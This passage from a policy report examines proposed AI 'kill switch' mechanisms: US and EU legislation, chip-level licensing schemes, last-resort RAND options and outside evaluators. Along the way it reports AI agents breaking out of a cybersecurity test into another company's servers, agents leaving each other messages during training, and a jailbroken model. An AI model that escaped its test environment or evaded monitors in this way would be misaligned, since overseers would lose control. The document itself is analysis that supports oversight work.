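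The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify its users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable". Government inspectors then verify this through an audit, remote data or a visit, and the secretary reports to Congress. The shutdown itself has no deadline in hours or minutes.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and if the secretary does not answer, the request is refused. The company would therefore have a decision within about a week, and could then go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. That is better than anything Anthropic had in June. But the official who gave the order hears the first appeal, and only the company can use the procedure, so a customer in Legion's position could not.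 The bill also lacks an expiry date for orders and a test for lifting them, both of which the four members of Congress had asked Lutnick about.

Penalties run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would be hard to ignore, since a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test would owe a full year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

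The deterrent weakens as companies grow. At $20 million a day, fines come to $7.3 billion a year, and a company whose covered systems bring in more than that would take in more each day than it was fined. Had Anthropic defied such an order for the 18 days of the June episode, the maximum fine would have been $360 million, or about 0.04 per cent of the company's valuation at the time, which News Times (2026) put at more than $900 billion. The government could also ask a court to intervene, and a large company would probably fear an injunction more than the fine. Setting the penalty as a share of revenue would be a simpler solution.

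### Applying the bill to real incidents

In their announcement, the bill's sponsors mentioned the Hugging Face break-in and the shutdown of Fable and Mythos, and promised that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, which is the natural reading of the bill. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs by the time they entered another company's servers. But the bill does not attach that condition to "other structured testing", and a company fighting an order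 would rely on that phrase.

The dates may explain the mismatch. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so its drafters almost certainly didn't have that incident in mind. They had a sound reason to include some exclusion, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a successful test shouldn't bring in the government. If the exclusion applied only to conduct that stays inside the test environment, it would serve that purpose and the text would still cover a break-in at another company.

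Even a corrected definition would have done little to help Hugging Face in July, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Counting from OpenAI's alert of 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, three weeks after the main intrusion ended and well after OpenAI told the public.

The June jailbreak matches the bill's definitions even less well. Fable did what the Amazon researchers asked, caused no known damage and hid nothing from its monitors. Saying that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend would stretch a definition written for systems that act on their own, and the researchers' work looks very much like testing. The bill would cover a jailbreak once criminals had used it to cause $100 million in damage, but Commerce acted in June before any such damage had occurred. The announcement includes a promise to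 deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not among the four incidents.

The bill applies only if a company makes the technology available to others, so a research model that no customer can reach appears to fall outside it, even if thousands of employees use the model. Some of the most capable models are used only internally for weeks or months before release, and the bill may give a developer a small reason to keep its strongest model in-house for longer. The secretary could probably widen the definition by rule, although a company could object that this goes beyond what Congress wrote.

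In an interview reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out including them later in a system of alerts. The bill would not apply to downloaded weights, but it might still cover a cloud company that hosts a large open-weight model if the company's revenue from such models were high enough.

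In every kind of case, the secretary may give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Supporters describe the power differently. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the announcement that it would apply when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The group's own statement, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), also refers to shutdowns "in the face of catastrophic risks". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part on graduated measures that companies may have to be able to take, but it does not give the secretary power to order those measures on the basis of a risk alone.

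This is less of a weakness than it appears, because three of the four incidents can come before any harm. If a system had hidden its actions from a monitor, an official could act without waiting for ten deaths. But the power does not cover evidence of danger without misconduct, such as a test showing that a public model could help someone attack a power grid. Commerce believed it faced something like this in June. Adding "or is about to occur" would cover such cases, and the bill already uses similar words where it lets the secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General. The change would also lead to more orders based on mistaken predictions, so the bill would need a stronger requirement for technical evidence than it has now.

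### The bills in Congress

In August Lieu said the bill needed to pass before the end of the year, but by mid-September that looked unlikely. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut". If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

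Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has a simpler proposal. He wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

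Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before regulating it, and that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

Paul's complaint about breadth is reasonable for a mandate without clear limits, and the House bill partly addresses it with thresholds for computing power and revenue. A small medical software firm would not meet the revenue test, but a very large one might, because the bill extends to systems that incorporate someone else's model. Kennedy's bill avoids giving officials a power they could abuse, but it leaves the decision with the company, so OpenAI's staff would still have been free to let the July test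 continue.

Other AI bills have fared no better. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected neither these proposals nor Kennedy's to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, then met the same obstacle as Kennedy when a Republican objection blocked his AI safety bill, as Belmore reported on 1 October (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). After such an objection, supporters need Senate floor time for a full debate and vote, which they had not secured. One objection does not show that a majority opposes a bill.

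### California's vetoed bill and the European power

California came close to requiring an off switch two years earlier. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer. In these respects the state bill went further than Lieu's, which does not cover training or companies that only rent out machines. But it gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

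Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's finding that its small Haiku model could reproduce the Fable exploit gives some support to the first objection, which also applies to Lieu's bill. A cost threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms, but a model's cost is only a rough indication of how dangerous it is. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but not to have an off switch.

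Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder measures, such as reducing a serious risk found in its own evaluation. The act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum grows with the company, unlike the penalties in Lieu's bill.

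The European procedure also has more room for expertise and for concern about future harm. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to health, safety, security or society. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and discuss remedies with the provider before requesting any. It can take these steps before any incident occurs. They would answer many of the complaints about the June order, but they suit an investigation lasting weeks better than an emergency lasting hours.

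The European power has gaps like those in Lieu's bill. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would mostly not cover a model being tested inside a company. The act does cover open-weight models that pose a systemic risk, and the Commission could ask their developer to stop distributing them, but that would not affect existing copies. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so a developer in California could go on serving the same model to everyone else.

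## Switches built into chips, power and networks

A government order works only on a company that the government can reach. A thief with a copy of a model's weights can ignore it, and so can a smuggler who has moved chips abroad. Both still need working chips, electricity and usually a network connection, so some researchers want to build the off switch into these.

### Why proposals focus on chips

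Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for governing AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. The 19 authors, several of them then at OpenAI, name four properties that make compute easier to control:

- Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power.
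- Compute is excludable, meaning that a government or seller can keep chips from someone.
- Officials can measure it.
- A handful of firms dominate chip design, manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule for those firms would affect nearly every advanced chip made afterwards.

The paper's ideas for enforcement include limiting how many chips can be linked together, enforcing rules remotely through hardware, and having several parties share control of risky training runs. Its authors differed widely on which of these, if any, would be desirable. They warned that such controls could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate power. They recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and using the controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

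The four properties apply better to training than to inference, which needs far fewer chips. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested that software against users who disguise their work.

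### A keep-alive signal, step by step

Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities each minute. If the message doesn't come, "the system does not operate", so the authorities would stop a chip by withholding the message. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that this is better than sending an "off" command because no command can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

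Petrie's own design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition or the routing of its data. Permission to run works like this:

1. When the owner switches the chip on, every block starts with an allowance of zero, so the chip can't yet do useful work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
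3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a private key, a secret code that it keeps away from the chips. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
5. If the signature is valid and matches the number that the block generated, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
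6. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Petrie doesn't settle who should sign, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. The signing system could also require several key-holders to cooperate.

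Nitzberg's signal is limited by time, while Petrie's allowance is limited by how much work the chip does. An owner could therefore make an allowance last ten times as long by running the chip at a tenth of its normal speed. A time limit would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

When an allowance runs out, the chip stops calculating. The owner can resume from the last save once a new licence arrives, but customers using the model are cut off as abruptly as in any other outage.

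The chip can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a lost message, so people have to handle any appeal. The owner would ask the authority to reconsider, probably with evidence of what the chips were running. If the authority agreed, it would sign a new number and the chip would restart without physical repair. Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the data centre on a storage device if the network is down. The design doesn't specify who would hear appeals or how quickly. A regulator could issue short-term licences while it considered a low-risk case, which would be gentler than the procedure in Lieu's bill.

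A defective block is harder to deal with. Nobody could safely offer a tool that overrides it, because a thief could use it too. The owner would probably have to replace the chip.

The blocks also can't detect which model is running. To stop one model, the authority has to know which chips it is using. A cooperative cloud company could find out from its billing records, which show the number and type of chips each customer rents. Without that information, the authority would have to either let the model run or withhold licences from a large group of chips, including those of lawful users.

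### How often should a chip check?

A chip that needs a signal every minute to keep running can be stopped quickly, but it also stops if a signal is lost. Suppose 100,000 chips each check for a signal once a minute, or 144 million times a day in total. If one signal in a million goes missing, 144 chips a day stop by mistake, or one every ten minutes. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so a single false stop can interrupt a whole run.

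If a chip stops only after two misses in a row, and misses are independent, the chance that a given pair of consecutive signals both go missing is one in a trillion. The 100,000 chips together would then have about one false stop every 19 years, but a real stop would take a minute longer.

But misses are rarely independent. A broken cable that blocks one message will probably block the next. If a second miss follows the first even a tenth of the time, the chips have about 14 false stops a day, 100,000 times the earlier figure.

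A fault at the authority would be worse. If its signing service failed for just over two minutes, all 100,000 chips could stop together, and customers couldn't move their work to spare chips because those would have stopped too. Setting chips to stop only after a third or fourth miss wouldn't help in an hour-long outage. Extra signing centres and separate network routes would help more, provided they didn't all depend on the same software or supplier.

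Petrie proposes making each licence last for days so that engineers have time to restore the connection, but this would also delay a deliberate stop. A three-day licence issued just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could have outlasted the main intrusion.

The difference between a minute and several days reflects different aims. Petrie is mainly concerned with stolen and diverted chips, for which a delay of a few days matters less, while Nitzberg's signal is meant for emergencies. An authority could issue long licences in normal times and switch to short ones during an alert, but the short ones would take effect only after the long ones expired.

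Frequent checks would also be hard to combine with thousands of blocks per chip. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each chip and two licences a day for each block, which comes to about 2,300 signatures a second for 100,000 chips. A licence every minute would require about 1.7 million signatures a second, all made with keys that the authority has to guard closely. A one-minute signal might therefore need a simpler scheme, perhaps one check for the whole chip, which would be easier to defeat.

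### A target for attackers

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in August 2025, calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that Nvidia's processors are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed to give the US government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and its existence undermined users' trust.

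Petrie's main design avoids some of these problems. The chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract, and a licence lets it run without giving anyone access to its data, whereas the Clipper Chip was built to allow such access. A rule covering only data-centre AI chips would also leave out most of the everyday devices on Nvidia's list, in line with Sastry and colleagues' advice to exclude small-scale computing.

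However, the authority's private key would be a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could unlock every chip that accepted it, and nobody could change the public key on existing chips because the manufacturer wires it in permanently. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and protecting the keys with specialised hardware, which would make these failures less likely, and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips a failure affects.

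An attacker can cause an outage without the key by blocking the licences. Long-lasting licences are the best defence against this, so Nvidia's objection is much stronger against Nitzberg's one-minute signal than against a licence that lasts for days.

### Buyers abroad, old chips and tampering

Foreign buyers may not want chips that another government can shut down. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator cited American AI experts as saying that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

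The Chinese regulator was suspicious even though Nvidia denied having any such switch. A real switch would give buyers better grounds for concern, because their data centres would depend on a foreign authority's continuing approval. Some would turn to Chinese chips, which an American authority couldn't switch off.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, argues that better control could lead to more exports, because officials who can verify where chips are can approve more sales. This argument is reasonable for location checks but weaker for off switches, since a buyer with nothing to hide about a chip's location may still object to a foreign authority being able to turn it off. Buyers might accept an authority run jointly by several countries more readily than an American one.

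New hardware doesn't affect chips that companies have already sold. For these, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. Existing chips could support this within a year if they can verify that firmware is genuine, prevent a return to an older version and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. But a firmware check is more vulnerable to physical attack than one built into hardware, and owners would first have to install it, which smugglers have no reason to do.

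Nvidia may not know whom to ask. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) argues that the company became rich without knowing where its chips went. The problem will shrink as data centres replace old chips, but a finished model may still run on the old ones.

An owner might also tamper with a chip to remove the check. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to make this impractical, because an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them. The aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so an occasional unlocked chip would be acceptable. A government would be harder to stop, since it may have influence over a chip's design or manufacture. To address this, Petrie proposes that inspectors audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

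Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as international nuclear inspections do. This standard is easier to meet, and it may be enough to deter a government that wants to stay in an agreement. It is less useful in an emergency, when inspectors might discover the tampering only after the chip has failed to stop.

### From designs to working hardware

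Ansari assessed 20 kinds of hardware control and found that those most useful for enforcing a treaty were the least developed. The study compares Petrie's blocks with two other ways to meter a chip's work. One, FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. The other uses performance counters that the H100 already has. It is the cheapest option and the easiest to defeat, because firmware can access the counters, which were designed for debugging.

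Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, citing earlier work that found no functional prototypes. According to an estimate Ansari quotes, leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and wide enough deployment would take another four years. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study appeared, the controls would come into wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, in which case a rule for a few firms would no longer be enough.

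*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) considers a full-chip kill switch too drastic for many threats, partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it only when necessary. Such a chip could support a graduated response. The paper also notes that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas that engineers couldn't build from.

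Tools for locating chips are much further along. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates a chip's location from server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

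Fleet Intelligence is for checking a chip's location, and Nvidia doesn't present it as a way to turn a chip off. But the software will no longer be optional for overseas neoclouds. This is a partial shift from Nvidia's position in August 2025, when it contrasted hardware switches with optional software that the customer controls.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), introduced in May, would allow these checks to use software, firmware or hardware. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before companies export them.

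The act could lead to an off switch, though it doesn't require one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, which could check what a chip is doing, reduce its performance or act as a kill switch. The center warns that the act could create new vulnerabilities.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had approved the Chip Security Act (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking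 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Its announcement on 30 November nevertheless suggests that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

The bill gained support in December after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included it and two other export control bills, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

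Location checks would help in an emergency even if the chips had no built-in switch. If officials know which building houses the chips, they can ask its operator or the local utility to disconnect them.

### Cutting off a region

Cutting the electricity to a whole region would be a poor way to stop a model, even if officials know only roughly where it is running. Homes and small businesses would lose power immediately, while a data centre with backup generators would keep running. By the time its fuel ran out, the cut could have seriously harmed hospitals and water supplies.

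Cutting a region's network links would isolate the model without stopping it. The model could no longer reach outside systems or send copies of itself elsewhere, but it could still act on machines inside the region, and any copies outside would be unaffected. Businesses would lose payments and communications, and engineers would lose remote access to the machines they were trying to shut down. If the region's chips needed a keep-alive signal, the cut would eventually stop them and every lawful job they were running.

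Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. But if a model had copied itself around the world, stopping it might require shutting down the internet, or large parts of it, according to Vox.

### RAND's last-resort options

Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". In a RAND study of November 2025, Vermeer examined three measures with worldwide reach that the United States could, in theory, take alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes the study as preliminary, and it does not cover more local measures.

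The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, and could damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. It would cause the worst collateral damage of the three, because it would affect hospitals' servers as well as a rogue model's. It might also fail to disable its target, since some data centres could be shielded or outside the affected area. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

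Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would disrupt banking, trade and emergency services almost everywhere. It would separate the copies of a rogue model but leave them running, and people would have to coordinate the search for each copy without the internet. The United States also doesn't control all the networks, so other countries could keep theirs on.

The third option would use what Hall calls "hunter/killer" agents to track down and disrupt the rogue system. If they worked, they would probably cause the least collateral damage, because they could act on particular machines. However, they would have to enter computers without their owners' consent, and they would be hard to supervise because they would need to spread widely and act quickly. A mistake in their design could create a second system that nobody could stop. Hall describes this idea as far more speculative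 than existing security tools.

None of the three is a dependable off switch. Vermeer told Hall that intervening on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". That makes it more important to stop a model while it is still running in a few known places.

Officials would also have to identify the source of an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know was who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. If the United States cut another country's networks before it knew who was responsible, that country could reasonably treat the cut as an attack.

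## Who would share the power to halt

In both of the main incidents of 2026, a single party had the power to halt. The Commerce Department alone forced Anthropic's models offline in June, and OpenAI's own staff let the July test continue. Lieu's bill would also give that power to one official. Proposals for collective supervision differ in what each supervisor would see, what it could order and who could overrule it, and most are not law.

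So far, American law mainly requires AI developers to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Officials who learn of a danger from a developer's disclosures still need some other power to stop it.

Federal testing before release is voluntary. In early August the White House reviewed a testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government would protect developers' intellectual property in return for early access to their models (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Government testers might see a dangerous model before the public does, but the company can ignore the test result.

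### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary outside testers, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. That access could matter a great deal in an emergency. Someone who tested only finished models could not have noticed the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other during training in May.

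The research non-profit METR supplied the first such team in October. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

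Another METR project shows how much such removals can matter. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

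For that study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company declined to supply the full report or the missing information. Its head of UK and Ireland conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

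METR has the right to reveal that Anthropic cut something, so the company couldn't delete an awkward finding unnoticed. But the committee has to take METR's conclusion on trust. If five bodies supervised a company and four of them knew only what the fifth was allowed to publish, together they would know little more than the fifth alone. A government body with security clearance could read the removed passages without passing them to competitors, which would meet most of Anthropic's stated concern.

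Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Anthropic's test of independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), concentrates on whether evaluators own shares in the company or depend on it.

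The complaint about closeness is fair but hard to act on quickly, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know each other. A strict rule would exclude much of the available expertise. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also supplying evaluators, has a different conflict of interest because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic admits that the field has no settled funding system and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

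Gyges's point about authority is more serious for an off switch. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks, but those inspectors work for an agency that can give the banks orders. METR can publish a warning, which would embarrass Anthropic and might alert a regulator, but it can't stop a training run. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could protest but would see nothing further.

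### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would extend outside checks to more of the industry. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Under the two-page document, companies training and deploying frontier models should monitor them during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

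An auditor of this kind might have noticed before the July break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning in the cybersecurity tests, but the auditor could not have ordered the tests to stop. Only the board committee, of the bodies in the accord, comes close to having that power, and its members are directors of the company that would lose money from a halt.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the companies will help write the rules that their auditors apply.

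On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines do make it easier to see which companies have kept the promise, since each should have an auditor by January.

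### Removing a model from the market

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, has proposed a legal off switch that works through the market. In a December 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*, she described a national registry of frontier models. She developed the idea with Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell a government agency each model's size, capabilities, safety test results and safeguards, as well as the data, methods and computing power used to build it. The agency would then have much of the kind of information that Anthropic now withholds from outsiders.

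It would then be illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services. If the agency found a serious weakness, it could remove the model from the register. Customers would have to stop buying it, and banks would have to treat the developer like any other business without a valid registration. Investors would no longer have a reason to fund the next version.

Hadfield's main argument is that the government would not have to enforce the register alone. People tend to doubt that any government is strong enough because they imagine it sending the police after those who break its rules. Employers already check workers' visas, and banks already check their customers, because they face penalties if they don't, so the government needs no inspector in each bank. In the same way, every large customer's legal department would help enforce the register, and a developer that defied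 the agency could not keep its sales unless its customers defied it too.

The ban on giving models away also makes this one of the few proposals that would cover open-weight models, because a hosting company that kept offering a struck-off model would be breaking the law.

A register is much less useful against a model that isn't for sale, such as those in OpenAI's July test, or against a thief who runs stolen weights for private use. Loss of sales also takes effect slowly compared with a two-day attack. Deregistration therefore suits a model with a persistent fault better than an agent that is breaking into a server.

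Hadfield would begin with disclosure alone, partly because nobody yet knew which tests and limits to impose. The agency would build expertise and could later add conditions, such as passing a particular test, until registration became a licence. Countries could demand the same from foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens. She expected some people to cheat, but pointed out that without a law the authorities can't prosecute them.

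Hadfield has also worked with Jack Clark of Anthropic on a proposal for "regulatory markets". The government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Private firms can pay higher salaries than a ministry and may adapt faster to new technology. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, so the government has to supervise the regulators and withdraw the licences of any that are too lax.

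The small number of frontier developers makes this harder. A regulator with one or two large customers can't risk losing either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from nothing. But a government evaluator can also be weak. The proposed framework the institute was commenting on would require developers to have their models tested by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but would not let the center block the release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed center would let models through by default.

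### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei's June essay bases its proposal for regulating AI on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An outside body, either a government agency or licensed private evaluators, would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers. The law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

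Under this arrangement, an evaluator would supply the evidence and a government would give the order, so neither could halt a model alone. This would appeal to developers after the dispute over Fable, because officials would need more than a phone call and a verbal report of one jailbreak to stop a model.

A later draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Lieu's bill has lower thresholds, ten deaths or $100 million, but they apply to harm that has already happened, while Anthropic's draft would let officials act on a threat. If Anthropic's own account of the Amazon jailbreak is accurate, its draft would also have ruled out the order that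 took Fable offline.

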